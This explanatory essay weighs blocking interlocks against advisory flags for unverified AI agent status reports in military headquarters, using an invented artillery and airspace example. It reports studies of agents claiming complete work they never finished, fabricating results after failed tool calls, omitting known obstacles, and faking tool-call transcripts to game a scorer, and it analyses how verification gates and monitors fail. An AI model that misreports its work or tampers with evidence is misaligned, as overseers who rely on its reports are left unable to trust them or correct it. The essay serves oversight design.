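# Should an AI agent's unverified report halt military action? Blocking and advisory checks compared

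## AI agents, status reports and the check against system records

Armed forces have begun to use AI agents for staff work. These programs carry out a task in a series of steps and then report on what they did. The report may be wrong, so a headquarters takes a risk if it bases its next move on it. Software can lower that risk by checking the report against the logs of the systems the agent used. Sometimes the logs will not support the report, and someone has to decide in advance whether the software should then hold the next action automatically or warn the staff and leave the decision to them.

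### What an agent is, and why its report matters

Most current agents run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text one small piece at a time. A language model alone can only write. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding, meaning tools, memory and planning loops. In rough outline, a person gives the agent a task, and the model writes a first step, such as a command to send a message. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next step, and this repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. The person then gets a report.

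An agent's status report is text from the same model that chose the agent's actions. It may be based on the results the tools returned, but nothing guarantees that. An agent can lose track of a failed step, or treat "message sent" as if it meant "message received", and still report that everything is done. How often this happens depends a good deal on the model and the task. The message system, meanwhile, logs every message sent and reply received, regardless of what the agent writes afterwards. These two kinds of evidence need separate names. A *status claim* is an agent's statement that it has carried out an action or that a condition now holds. An *execution record* is evidence of what happened that comes from the system the agent acted on, not from the agent.

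Military headquarters relied on status reports long before software produced any of them. Officers in a division headquarters can see almost nothing of what they direct. They learn from a report that engineers have cleared a road, and they send a convoy down it because of that report. A false report does little harm until someone takes a *downstream action*, a later action that is safe or useful only if the status claim is true. Here, the downstream action is driving the convoy down the road, which still has mines in it if the report is false.

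Newer command software shortens the time between a report and the action taken on it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven Smart System, its main AI-enabled targeting software. In them, a user can pick a target that the AI has detected, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, order the strike and then watch the effects. A Marine Corps account of an exercise called Ivy Sting credits Maven with speeding up fire missions, which are orders to artillery to engage a target. Ivy Sting was a trial, and the account discusses machine learning in general, not language-model agents.

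The Army's next command system would tie reports and actions together even more closely. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports that it will replace separate systems for artillery fire, logistics and airspace with one that unifies their data. The Army tested the prototype at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, and the general whose division used it called it "functional but not optimized". Once artillery and airspace control share data, an entry that marks airspace as closed could release a fire mission without one officer phoning another. The shared data would also make the entry much easier to check.

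### How far US forces use agents

AI agents are most widely used for ordinary work. GenAI.mil is the in-house AI platform of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. In June 2026 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), reported that the platform had more than 1.6 million users, who had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first six months. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, anyone in the department can build an agent without writing code, and one suggested use is writing after-action reports automatically. Presumably many of these agents are small assistants that draft documents, so the total is a poor guide to how many act on systems that matter in combat.

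One agent that people have used is the Spot Report Agent. A spot report is a short message about an event that someone has just observed. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built the agent for the White House task force on the 2026 World Cup, working with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the GenAI Task Force, said on November 6 that it had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. His team also worked with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut one workflow from 100 hours to 15. Neither figure measures accuracy. A spot report is also only similar to a status claim, because it describes an event in the world rather than the agent's own work.

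Army Cyber Command runs AI agents on a live network under supervision. Its Task Force Lexington started in April 2026 with agents for a handful of jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The task force trained the agents, tested them in an isolated environment and gradually let them onto the Army's part of the military network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said on October 12 that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He was judging his own program and gave no figures on errors or false reports.

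For now, a human stays in the loop on all of this work. Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, describes a governance board inside the command that decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that each team of agents checks in once a day with its human team, which reviews the work and retrains the agents where needed. He also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. A daily review may well suit work of that sort, but it would be no use for a decision that must be made within minutes.

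Agent Network, the agentic targeting tool that the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026, is closer to combat, but its stage of development is less clear. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It states that the network does not itself select or strike targets. The release also says the department "launched" the network, but it promises testing throughout development and fielding, and MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the effort will start with use cases in military decision-making and predictive targeting. The June announcement therefore seems to mark the start of a program rather than the delivery of a finished tool. Human control of strikes does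 not solve the problem of false reports, because a commander who makes every decision personally still bases it on what the agents show.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a defense intelligence security official outside the Agent Network program conceded that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who runs a firm called SINT Labs, said the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

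The Army is planning two other projects. Project Griffin would produce software to detect intruders on Army networks and respond within limits that human operators set. In mid-October the Army was about to name the first two companies. Army Cyber Command is also looking for offensive agents that would report back as little as possible, although no working tool is known, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

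The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review titled *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and GAO looked at a selection that included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes two agent projects from the review. In one, the Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with higher command. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are still developing the other, which gathers data for cyber operations into a single interface.

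GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and asked whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Seven said yes and three said they did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six said their offices had identified operational risks. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. The department's guidelines encourage monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo and do not have the standing of a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

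GAO warns that its ten cases cannot be generalized to the whole department. The answers are also dated, because officials gave them between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil, Task Force Lexington or Agent Network existed. The seven who said yes may have promised less than it seems, because an office can monitor outputs by looking for a drop in accuracy over several months, without checking each report against a log before the next action goes ahead.

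### The artillery example

The following case is invented. It retells no real incident and copies no particular program.

An enemy artillery battery is shelling a friendly infantry company. The division's guns can reach the battery, but their shells would pass through airspace that friendly helicopters use, and helicopter crews cannot see or avoid a shell. So before the guns fire, the airspace staff closes a block of sky along the shells' path, orders all aircraft to leave or stay out, and waits for every unit to acknowledge.

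In this headquarters, an AI agent handles the airspace closure. It drafts the order, sends it to the aviation units and collects the replies. It then reports that the airspace is closed and that every aircraft has acknowledged. The message system's log shows that the order went to every unit, but it contains no acknowledgement from one helicopter unit. The commander has already approved the fire mission, and the guns are due to fire in four minutes.

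The log doesn't show the reason for the gap. The crews may have acknowledged by voice radio, which leaves no entry in this log, and their helicopters may be on the ground many miles away. In that case, infantrymen would die under the shelling while the guns held fire to protect helicopters that weren't there. But it's also possible that the unit's equipment was down, nobody there has heard of the closure, and two of its helicopters are crossing the block now. Firing could then kill the crews. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can wait without serious harm, as most trains can once they have stopped. The guns have no safe state here, because waiting can kill as well as firing.

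### Reconciliation, and what to do when it fails

*Reconciliation* is the automatic comparison of a status claim with execution records. In the artillery case, software would split the agent's report into checkable statements and look for each one in the message log. The log shows that the order went out but not that every aircraft has acknowledged it. The statement that they all have is therefore an *unreconciled claim*, a status claim that no execution record yet confirms. Such a claim may still be true, as the crews on the ground with their voice radio show. Nor does a matching record of acknowledgement show that an aircraft has left. A crew that has acknowledged an order to leave may need another minute to fly clear, and the log would look the same before and after.

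The downstream action is the firing of the guns, and there are two basic ways to connect it to the result of the check.

An *interlock*, or blocking rule, prevents an action until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven has one that keeps it from running with the door open. Here the interlock would be in the software that passes firing orders to the guns, and it would withhold the order until the missing acknowledgement appeared in the log. If four minutes passed without one, the guns still would not fire. If it later emerged that the crews had acknowledged by radio, the hold would be a *false halt*, which is a hold on an action even though the status claim was true.

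An *advisory flag* warns the staff that a claim is unreconciled but leaves them free to proceed, much as a car still drives while its seat-belt chime sounds. In the headquarters, the officer who coordinates artillery fire would see a line on her screen naming the helicopter unit and the missing acknowledgement. She could try to reach the unit by radio or ask the commander for a delay, but the guns would fire on schedule if she did neither.

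Either rule can allow an *override*, a human decision to proceed despite a hold or a flag. In practice, an interlock with an override can work much like a flag, but the two still differ in what happens if the four minutes run out and nobody has done anything. Under the interlock the infantry goes on taking fire, while under the flag the shells go up through airspace that may not be clear. A military staff that relies on agents has to decide in advance whether, when a status claim is unreconciled, the software should hold the next action until a record or a person releases it, or warn the staff and let the action go ahead unless they stop it.

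## What an unverified claim is, and how often it is false

### The four results of reconciliation

Checking a status claim against execution records has four possible results. In the artillery case, the agent claims that every aircraft has acknowledged the airspace closure, but one helicopter unit is in doubt. The claim is *confirmed* if the message log contains an acknowledgement from that unit, and only a confirmed claim is reconciled. The claim is *contradicted* if the log contains an entry that would be unlikely if the claim were true, such as a request from the unit to resend a garbled order. The *record is missing* if the software can read the log but finds no reply from the unit, and a late record counts as missing until it arrives. The *record is unreachable* if the software cannot read the log because, for example, a link is down or a login has expired.

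How much a result proves depends on how often it turns up when claims are false compared with when they are true. If the crews had acknowledged, the reply about a garbled order would rarely be the last entry in the log. A missing record is weaker evidence, because true claims often leave no record. The crews may have answered by voice radio, a clerk may have filed their reply under another mission, or the log may update only every five minutes. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how complete the log normally is. If a bank's ledger has no entry for a payment, the payment almost certainly didn't happen, but the message log of a division under fire probably has many gaps.

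An unreachable log is usually not evidence for or against the claim, because the link to it would have been down whether or not the crews had acknowledged the order. The exception is a fault that cuts off the log and also stops the order from reaching the crews.

Even a confirmed claim may not establish everything the next action depends on. For example, a crew may have acknowledged the order but not yet flown clear. A record that the order was sent proves even less, because it doesn't show that anyone received the order or acted on it. Before the guns fire, a radar picture of an empty block would be much better evidence than acknowledgements from every crew.

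*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between steps and results in robotics. AI agents operated robot arms, and some tasks included an automatic check on whether each grasp or placement had worked. The check agreed with human observers on 88.6% of 149 actions, but it barely changed the agents' final reports. Without it, agents declared 14 of 16 failed episodes complete, and when they were notified of failed actions, they still declared 13 of 16 complete. The samples are tiny, but the result is easy to explain, because the check covers individual actions and an agent can pick up and put down every block correctly while still building the wrong house.

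### How often agents' claims are false

How much a missing record should worry a commander also depends on how often agents make false claims. Researchers have measured this for file reviews, customer service, robot handling and database lookups, none of which were military tasks. The studies also count different things, so their percentages mean little without the denominators.

The worst figures come from long file reviews. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough to fit in every model's working memory. The researchers put no pressure to cheat in the prompts and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single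 line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%.

An incomplete review does little harm if the agent discloses that it is incomplete. In 622 of the 774 incomplete runs (80.4%), the report was misleading. In 409 of these the agent claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all 1,140 runs, 55% ended in a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

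These rates are probably higher than a headquarters would see on short tasks. The researchers built demanding file sets partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against generalizing from five scenarios. Sending an order to six aviation units is a much shorter job than a code audit, although chasing acknowledgements from sixty units might be similarly tedious.

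Splitting the work among several agents did not make the reports more reliable. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. Runs with subagents covered more files, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that still fell short did not disclose the shortfall. This is a reason for some caution about the teams of agents that Army Cyber Command has mapped out, where one agent's report may depend on several others'.

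The evidence against the agents in this study was the transcript of their tool calls, which the testing software captured. This was enough for the experiment, but a transcript is weaker evidence than an execution record from the system the agent acted on. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluation group METR of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

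Customer-service agents make fewer false claims, and those in telecom make hardly any. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 runs by eight model families on a public test. In each run, an agent helps a simulated customer change a flight, return goods or fix a phone problem, and a program then compares the system's final state with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani calls a failure a false success if the agent told the customer the job was done. False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail domains and 3% in telecom.

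Unlike the other customers, the telecom customers can check the state of the system themselves. When an agent wrongly says the phone now works, the customer presumably soon corrects it, and the agent keeps working on the problem. If that is the explanation, an independent check prevents false claims as well as catching them. But only one domain had such customers, with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the link as a hypothesis for others to test.

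His percentages are shares of failures, but a headquarters needs to know what share of all claims is false. The published counts allow an estimate if we assume that every real success also ended in a claim of success. Airline and retail had 601 false successes and 4,538 real ones, so about 12% of claims would be false. Telecom had 15 false successes and 3,608 real ones, so about 0.4% would be false.

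Advani also reports a rate of 75.8% for AppWorld, a test in which agents do errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. That is a share of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an explicit verdict on its own work. The runs used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

Bai and colleagues tested much newer models and directly measured the share of claims that were false. Across 30 simulated tasks, 26.0% of the completion claims from Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, were false, as were 21.8% of those from Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex in 70.9%. For most of the false claims, the agent had not looked again before declaring the task complete. Robot handling is hard, so there were many failures to misreport. An agent that only sends messages should fail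 less often, but it would not necessarily report its failures more accurately.

A model seems much more likely to respond dishonestly when a failed tool returns "ok" than when it returns an error message. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had a model look up values in fictional company systems and made every lookup fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool had not supplied, or declined to answer for an invented reason. Under an ordinary workplace prompt, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool returned an error message. When it returned "ok" with something unusable, the rate ranged from 3.5% for an answer cut off before the value to 45.3% for a blacked-out one. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is small and no longer recent, so the contrast between the two kinds of failure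 is more informative than the exact rates.

In the same study, the researchers told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A military developer could add the same instruction in an afternoon, but it may not work as well on a different model doing a different job.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. The other reason was its tendency to go beyond what users had authorized, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. The safety report published with them,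 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The summary doesn't give a rate for these omissions, so the calculation below can't include them.

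Omissions pose another problem for reconciliation. Software that checks each statement in a report against a matching record will find nothing wrong with a report that leaves out the helicopter unit, because there is no statement to check. To catch the omission, the software has to work from a list of what must be true before the guns can fire and look for a record of each item, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

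Nobody has established why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suspect the cause is training in which a convincing report earns as much reward as finished work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and it tried to correct them by rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review test came after that correction, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

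### What share of unreconciled claims is false

Suppose that 5% of an agent's status claims are false, and that the software finds no confirming record for 90% of the false claims and 8% of the true ones. A false claim can still appear confirmed if it matches the wrong record, such as an acknowledgement of yesterday's order. These figures are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are then false and 950 true. The software finds no record for 45 of the false claims and 76 of the true ones, so 121 claims are unreconciled. The share of these that is false is

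(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08) = 0.045 / 0.121 ≈ 37%.

A missing record therefore raises the probability that the claim is false from 5% to 37%, though most unreconciled claims are still true. Among the 879 claims that the software confirms, 5 are false, or about 0.6%. Whether 37% is enough to justify a hold depends on how much harm waiting and acting would each do.

The answer depends heavily on the 5% figure. About 60% of unreconciled claims would be false at the 12% estimated from Advani's airline and retail runs, but only about 4% at the 0.4% for telecom. Treating an unreconciled claim as false could therefore be right most of the time in one headquarters and almost always wrong in another, even with the same software and logs.

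Suppose that jamming (radio interference that blocks signals) raises the share of true claims without a record from 8% to 40%. There are now 380 unreconciled true claims and still 45 false ones, so the share that is false falls to 45 out of 425, or about 11%. The software has more than three times as many claims to hold or flag, and each is less likely to be false. The effect is the same whether the jamming is incidental or the enemy is using it to trigger holds.

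The software can preserve some of the lost information by reporting missing records separately from unreachable ones. Suppose that jamming cuts the software off from the logs for about 35% of claims, true and false alike, and changes nothing else. That is enough to leave 40% of true claims without a record. Among the cut-off claims, 5% are false, the same as before anyone checked. Where the software can still read the log, 37% of claims with no record are false, the same as without jamming. A system that labels both groups "unverified" would give staff a single figure of 11%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The software can't separate the two groups if jamming stops replies from reaching the log, because it can then read the log but finds no record.

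All of this assumes that jamming leaves the 5% unchanged, which is doubtful. Jamming hides the records of orders that arrived, but it also stops other orders from arriving. Work that would have succeeded then fails, and each failure can lead to a false report. The two effects also tend to hit the same units. A helicopter unit whose radios are jammed can't acknowledge the closure and probably hasn't heard of it, so the claims without records are the ones most likely to be false.

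| Conditions | False claims | True claims without a record | Unreconciled claims per 1,000 | Share of these that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 8% | 121 | 37% |
| Jamming, false claims unchanged | 5% | 40% | 425 | 11% |
| Jamming, false claims double | 10% | 40% | 450 | 20% |
| Jamming, false claims quadruple | 20% | 40% | 500 | 36% |

If jamming quadruples the rate of false claims, an unreconciled claim is almost as suspect as it was in normal conditions. No study has measured how large the rise would be for a military agent. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that the rise would depend on how the failure reaches the agent. If the message system returns an error when a link drops, the agent may well report the failure correctly. But on a bad link, many systems accept a message, return "ok" and hold the message in a queue until the link comes back, or keep displaying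 the last position received. In the experiment, out-of-date answers marked "ok" led to dishonest responses 18.6% of the time. A headquarters could measure its own rate before a war by cutting links during an exercise and counting the false reports.

### Using a language model as the check

Because the logs may be patchy, developers can have a second language model, called an LLM judge, read the agent's work and judge whether the task is done. This is appealing because an LLM judge always gives an answer and needs no access to the systems the agent acted on.

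Advani tried five such judges with several prompts each on his customer-service runs. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. None of the judges scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, but an agent uses the same language when it mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one.

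A judge like that would make a poor trigger for an interlock. When the best one flagged the most suspicious tenth of the runs, it caught 13% of the false successes, and 58% of its flags were correct. The 58% is that high only because nearly half of the runs in the judges' test sample were false successes. The figures imply that the judge also flagged about 8% of the real successes. If 5% of claims are false, as assumed above, it would flag 6 or 7 false claims and 76 true ones in every 1,000, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The check against records in the earlier example also stops 76 true claims, but it stops 45 false ones. The 45 rests on an assumed catch rate, so the comparison is rough, but the records check would still catch more false claims than the judge unless its actual catch rate were far lower than assumed.

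These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and a better model with better evidence can do much better. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge the final camera images from failed robot episodes that the agent had declared complete. It caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model that had made the claims. These figures don't show how many true claims the judge would reject. This judge had images of the table, however, while Advani's judges had only a transcript. A language model that compares a report with a radar picture or a message log is itself doing a form of reconciliation. One that reads only the agent's account is mostly judging how it is written, and a flag from it shouldn't be enough to hold a fire mission.

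Advani did better with a much simpler program that learns which words and phrases go with false successes. At the same flag rate, it caught 72% of them, and half of its flags were correct. But when he trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell from above 0.8 to below 0.7. It needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind to adapt to a new domain. A staff would probably stop using an agent before collecting 50 proven false reports from it.

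## Fail-closed interlocks and the argument for them

### How an interlock works

An interlock on the guns starts with a list of conditions that the staff writes well before any fire mission. These conditions must be met before the guns may fire through airspace that helicopters use. For example, every aviation unit in the area must have been sent the closure order and have acknowledged it. The list is part of the firing order, not the agent's report.

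When a firing order comes in, a program called a gate checks the message log for a record of each required item. If it finds them all, it passes the order to the guns. If the helicopter unit's acknowledgement is missing, it holds the order and shows the staff why. It should check again as new messages arrive. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that some monitors stay in a state of violation after a single forbidden attempt, and a system that blocks on every violation will then reject later requests that are safe. A gate built like that would keep holding the order even after the unit had sent its acknowledgement.

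*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images as well as text, puts the rule formally. Write G(a) for the set of conditions on which an action a depends. Then

a runs ⇒ the gate has accepted evidence for every condition in G(a).

Evidence counts only if it matches the condition, comes from a trusted source and has a high enough confidence level. The paper calls this result modest because it follows from the definition of the gate and doesn't show that the checks behind it would work in practice.

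The gate has to sit outside the agent. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model can propose an action and fill in the details, but only the gate can turn the proposal into a command that runs. The evidence the gate checks also has to come from outside the agent. *IACDM* (2026) sets out a method for writing software with AI. In the method's first versions, the agent ticked a box for each finished step and the gate checked the boxes, so an agent that ticked them all got through whatever it had done. Later, a separate process recorded whether the software tests had run and passed, and the agent had no tool for writing to that record. Even then, an agent with access to the file system could have edited the record directly.

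The gate also has to deny a fire mission before it begins, because a later denial could not undo the strike. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denial before an action, which stops it, from denial afterwards, which lets the action run and only withholds its result.

Ferrando proves that a gate lets no forbidden effect through if four conditions hold. Every order to the guns must pass through the gate. The gate must reject every forbidden order, and a rejection or a failure of the gate must stop the guns. Checks and releases must happen one at a time, so that the gate's information is still correct when the guns fire. A real headquarters could easily break these conditions. If the battery also takes orders by voice radio, a hold in the software doesn't stop those orders. And if an officer lets a medical helicopter into the block just after the gate has found all the acknowledgements,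 the guns fire on a check that is out of date.

### When the gate itself fails

If the link to the log is down or the gate's software crashes, the gate cannot check for an acknowledgement. A *fail-closed* gate then holds the action, while a *fail-open* gate lets it go ahead. The staff can choose this behavior separately from what the gate does when it reads the log and finds no acknowledgement, so an interlock can block the action in that case and still let it go ahead when the check fails.

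Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, deliberately made their gates fail-open. They tested an airline customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that airline policy forbids. Before the agent changed a booking, the gates read the database and checked the change against a rule, such as whether the fare allows a cancellation. If a gate crashed, the software logged the error and let the change through, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't cause new false halts. With GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, four gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that test.

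Failing open protected the agent from gates that crashed, but not from gates that ran normally and misapplied a rule. In an audit, one gate had blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, while another had blocked 42 baggage changes, 40 of which were legitimate. Even when a block was correct, the agent didn't always go on to complete the task. On one task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five times.

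Letting actions through when the check crashes is reasonable for an airline, which can usually restore a booking. It is a much worse choice for the guns. Jamming can cut off the log and the helicopters at once, so a fail-open gate would tend to let the guns fire just when the closure was most likely to have failed. *Faramesh* (2026) makes a similar criticism of systems that only watch logs after the event. When entries are lost or late, these systems degrade silently, and the action has already gone ahead. Failing closed also has a drawback, because every break in the link stops the guns, including the many breaks during which the crews did acknowledge.

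*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends labeling actions "unevaluated" when the check reaches no verdict. Counting them as compliant would make an agent look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be, and counting them as violations would make it look worse. A headquarters that measures its agents' error rate in an exercise would need the same label, or a day of bad radio links would distort the figure.

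### What the gate cannot catch

Even a gate that never crashes checks only what is on its list. *Bounded Loops* (2026) catalogs seven ways in which a gate passes work it should block, and one is that someone gave a requirement to the worker but not to the gate. Suppose an officer tells the agent to also warn a neighboring brigade's drone operators, but nobody adds them to the gate's list. If the agent forgets to warn them, the gate still finds every acknowledgement on its list and allows the guns to fire.

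Another entry in the catalog is a checker that searches only for what is in its own reference data. A gate that takes its list of aviation units from the division's roster would miss a visiting helicopter unit. A third is "hollowing", where a document keeps its structure but loses its content, and the gate checks only the structure. *Bounded Loops* counts 14 instances. In the artillery case, a unit might answer the closure order in the correct format with the words "unable to comply for ten minutes". A gate that checks only for a reply would count this as an acknowledgement.

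These failures are easy to miss. Two of the seven were in code written by people who had just spent a week studying the problem. *Bounded Loops* found that developers document where their gates are too lenient but don't notice where they are too strict, so a developer's own account is likely to understate false halts. It is not known how common each failure is outside that project.

A true record can also mislead when the action it describes had no effect, as when a crew has acknowledged the closure but not yet flown clear. Ferrando likewise treats an attempt and its effect as separate observations. Reading the same log more thoroughly won't help, so the list needs a condition that a different system can confirm, such as radar showing that the block is empty.

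### Soundness and transparency

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a gate can achieve in principle. He calls a gate *sound* if no forbidden action gets through, whatever the agent proposes. He calls it *transparent* if it never stops or changes an action as long as everything the agent proposes is permitted. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by blocking nothing.

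Ray proves that a gate that can judge every condition perfectly can be both sound and transparent, but only for what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules of the form "never do X", where any violation is complete at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it. The gate must also be able to recognize that moment from the history so far. "Never fire until every unit has acknowledged" qualifies, because the gate can follow the sequence of events and refuse exactly the step that would break the rule.

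Ray's example of a rule that no such gate can enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The gate has to release or block the payment before the agent can confirm it. If it releases the payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back, but blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed. Similarly, an interlock on the guns can't ensure that every fire mission is followed by a report on its effects.

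The proof assumes perfect judgment of whether the condition is met. Software that reads the log comes close to that when the condition is that an acknowledgement was received, but not when it is that the airspace is empty. A gate can therefore be sound with respect to the log and still let the guns fire through an occupied block of airspace.

Ray describes imperfect judgment with two error rates. The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that the gate releases, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it holds. For any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no rule or combination of rules can beat without new information.

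The earlier example of 1,000 claims shows how steep this trade can be. There the software found no record for 90% of false claims and 8% of true ones. If the gate holds every claim without a record, it misses 10% of the false claims and blocks 8% of the true ones. The only way to miss fewer with the same log is to hold some of the claims that do have a record. If the gate holds a share h of those, picked at random, then

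miss rate = 0.10 × (1 − h)
false-block rate = 0.08 + 0.92 × h.

Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% requires an h of 0.5, which raises the false-block rate from 8% to 54%. Reducing the miss rate to zero requires holding everything. Nobody would run a headquarters this way, but there is no better way to get the miss rate below 10% using only the log. A radar picture could provide a better way because it adds new information.

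Ray also gives a method for choosing a gate's threshold from examples of known violations. It guarantees that the average miss rate won't exceed a chosen target, provided that future violations resemble the examples, but it may do so by blocking everything. He tried it with 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were malicious. With a target of 5%, the method set every judge's threshold so that it blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the permitted instructions.

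The result at 5% is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. Ray split the examples in half, which left 17 or 18 violations for setting each threshold. The standard form of the method needs at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. A military developer would therefore need many proven false reports to guarantee a low miss rate.

In a separate test, Ray let gates block a working agent's calls. One gate blocked 78% of them, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The gates were small language models, so a check against records could do far better. The test also showed that a block changes what an agent does next. Ray proves that two systems can look identical in records made without a gate and still behave differently with one, because after a block one agent stops and the other tries a new violation. A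 headquarters would therefore have to test an interlock by running exercises with it switched on.

### The argument for holding the action

The case for a fail-closed interlock on unreconciled claims has four premises:

1. The agent's word is not evidence that it did the thing.
2. Acting on a false claim can do irreversible harm.
3. Hurried staff will not reliably catch a false claim.
4. Waiting does less harm than acting wrongly.

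If all four are true, the software should hold the action until a record or a person releases it.

The premise about the agent's word is slightly too strong. If 95% of an agent's claims are true, its word is worth something, but mostly because the agent usually does the job. In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes that had failed. If it also claimed success in every episode that had worked, its claim would multiply the odds of success by 1 / 0.821, or about 1.2. The staff would learn very little from the report beyond what they could guess from the agent's track record, and this is enough for the argument to hold.

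The more of an action the staff can undo, the weaker the case for blocking it. Artillery carries a real risk of irreversible harm because no one can recall a shell after firing it. The risk is lower with many other downstream actions. For example, a convoy that sets out because of a false report can turn around if the correction arrives before it reaches the mines.

Whether staff would catch a false claim surely depends on how many warnings they get and how much time they have. The officer in the artillery case has four minutes and one line on a screen, so the premise is at least plausible for her.

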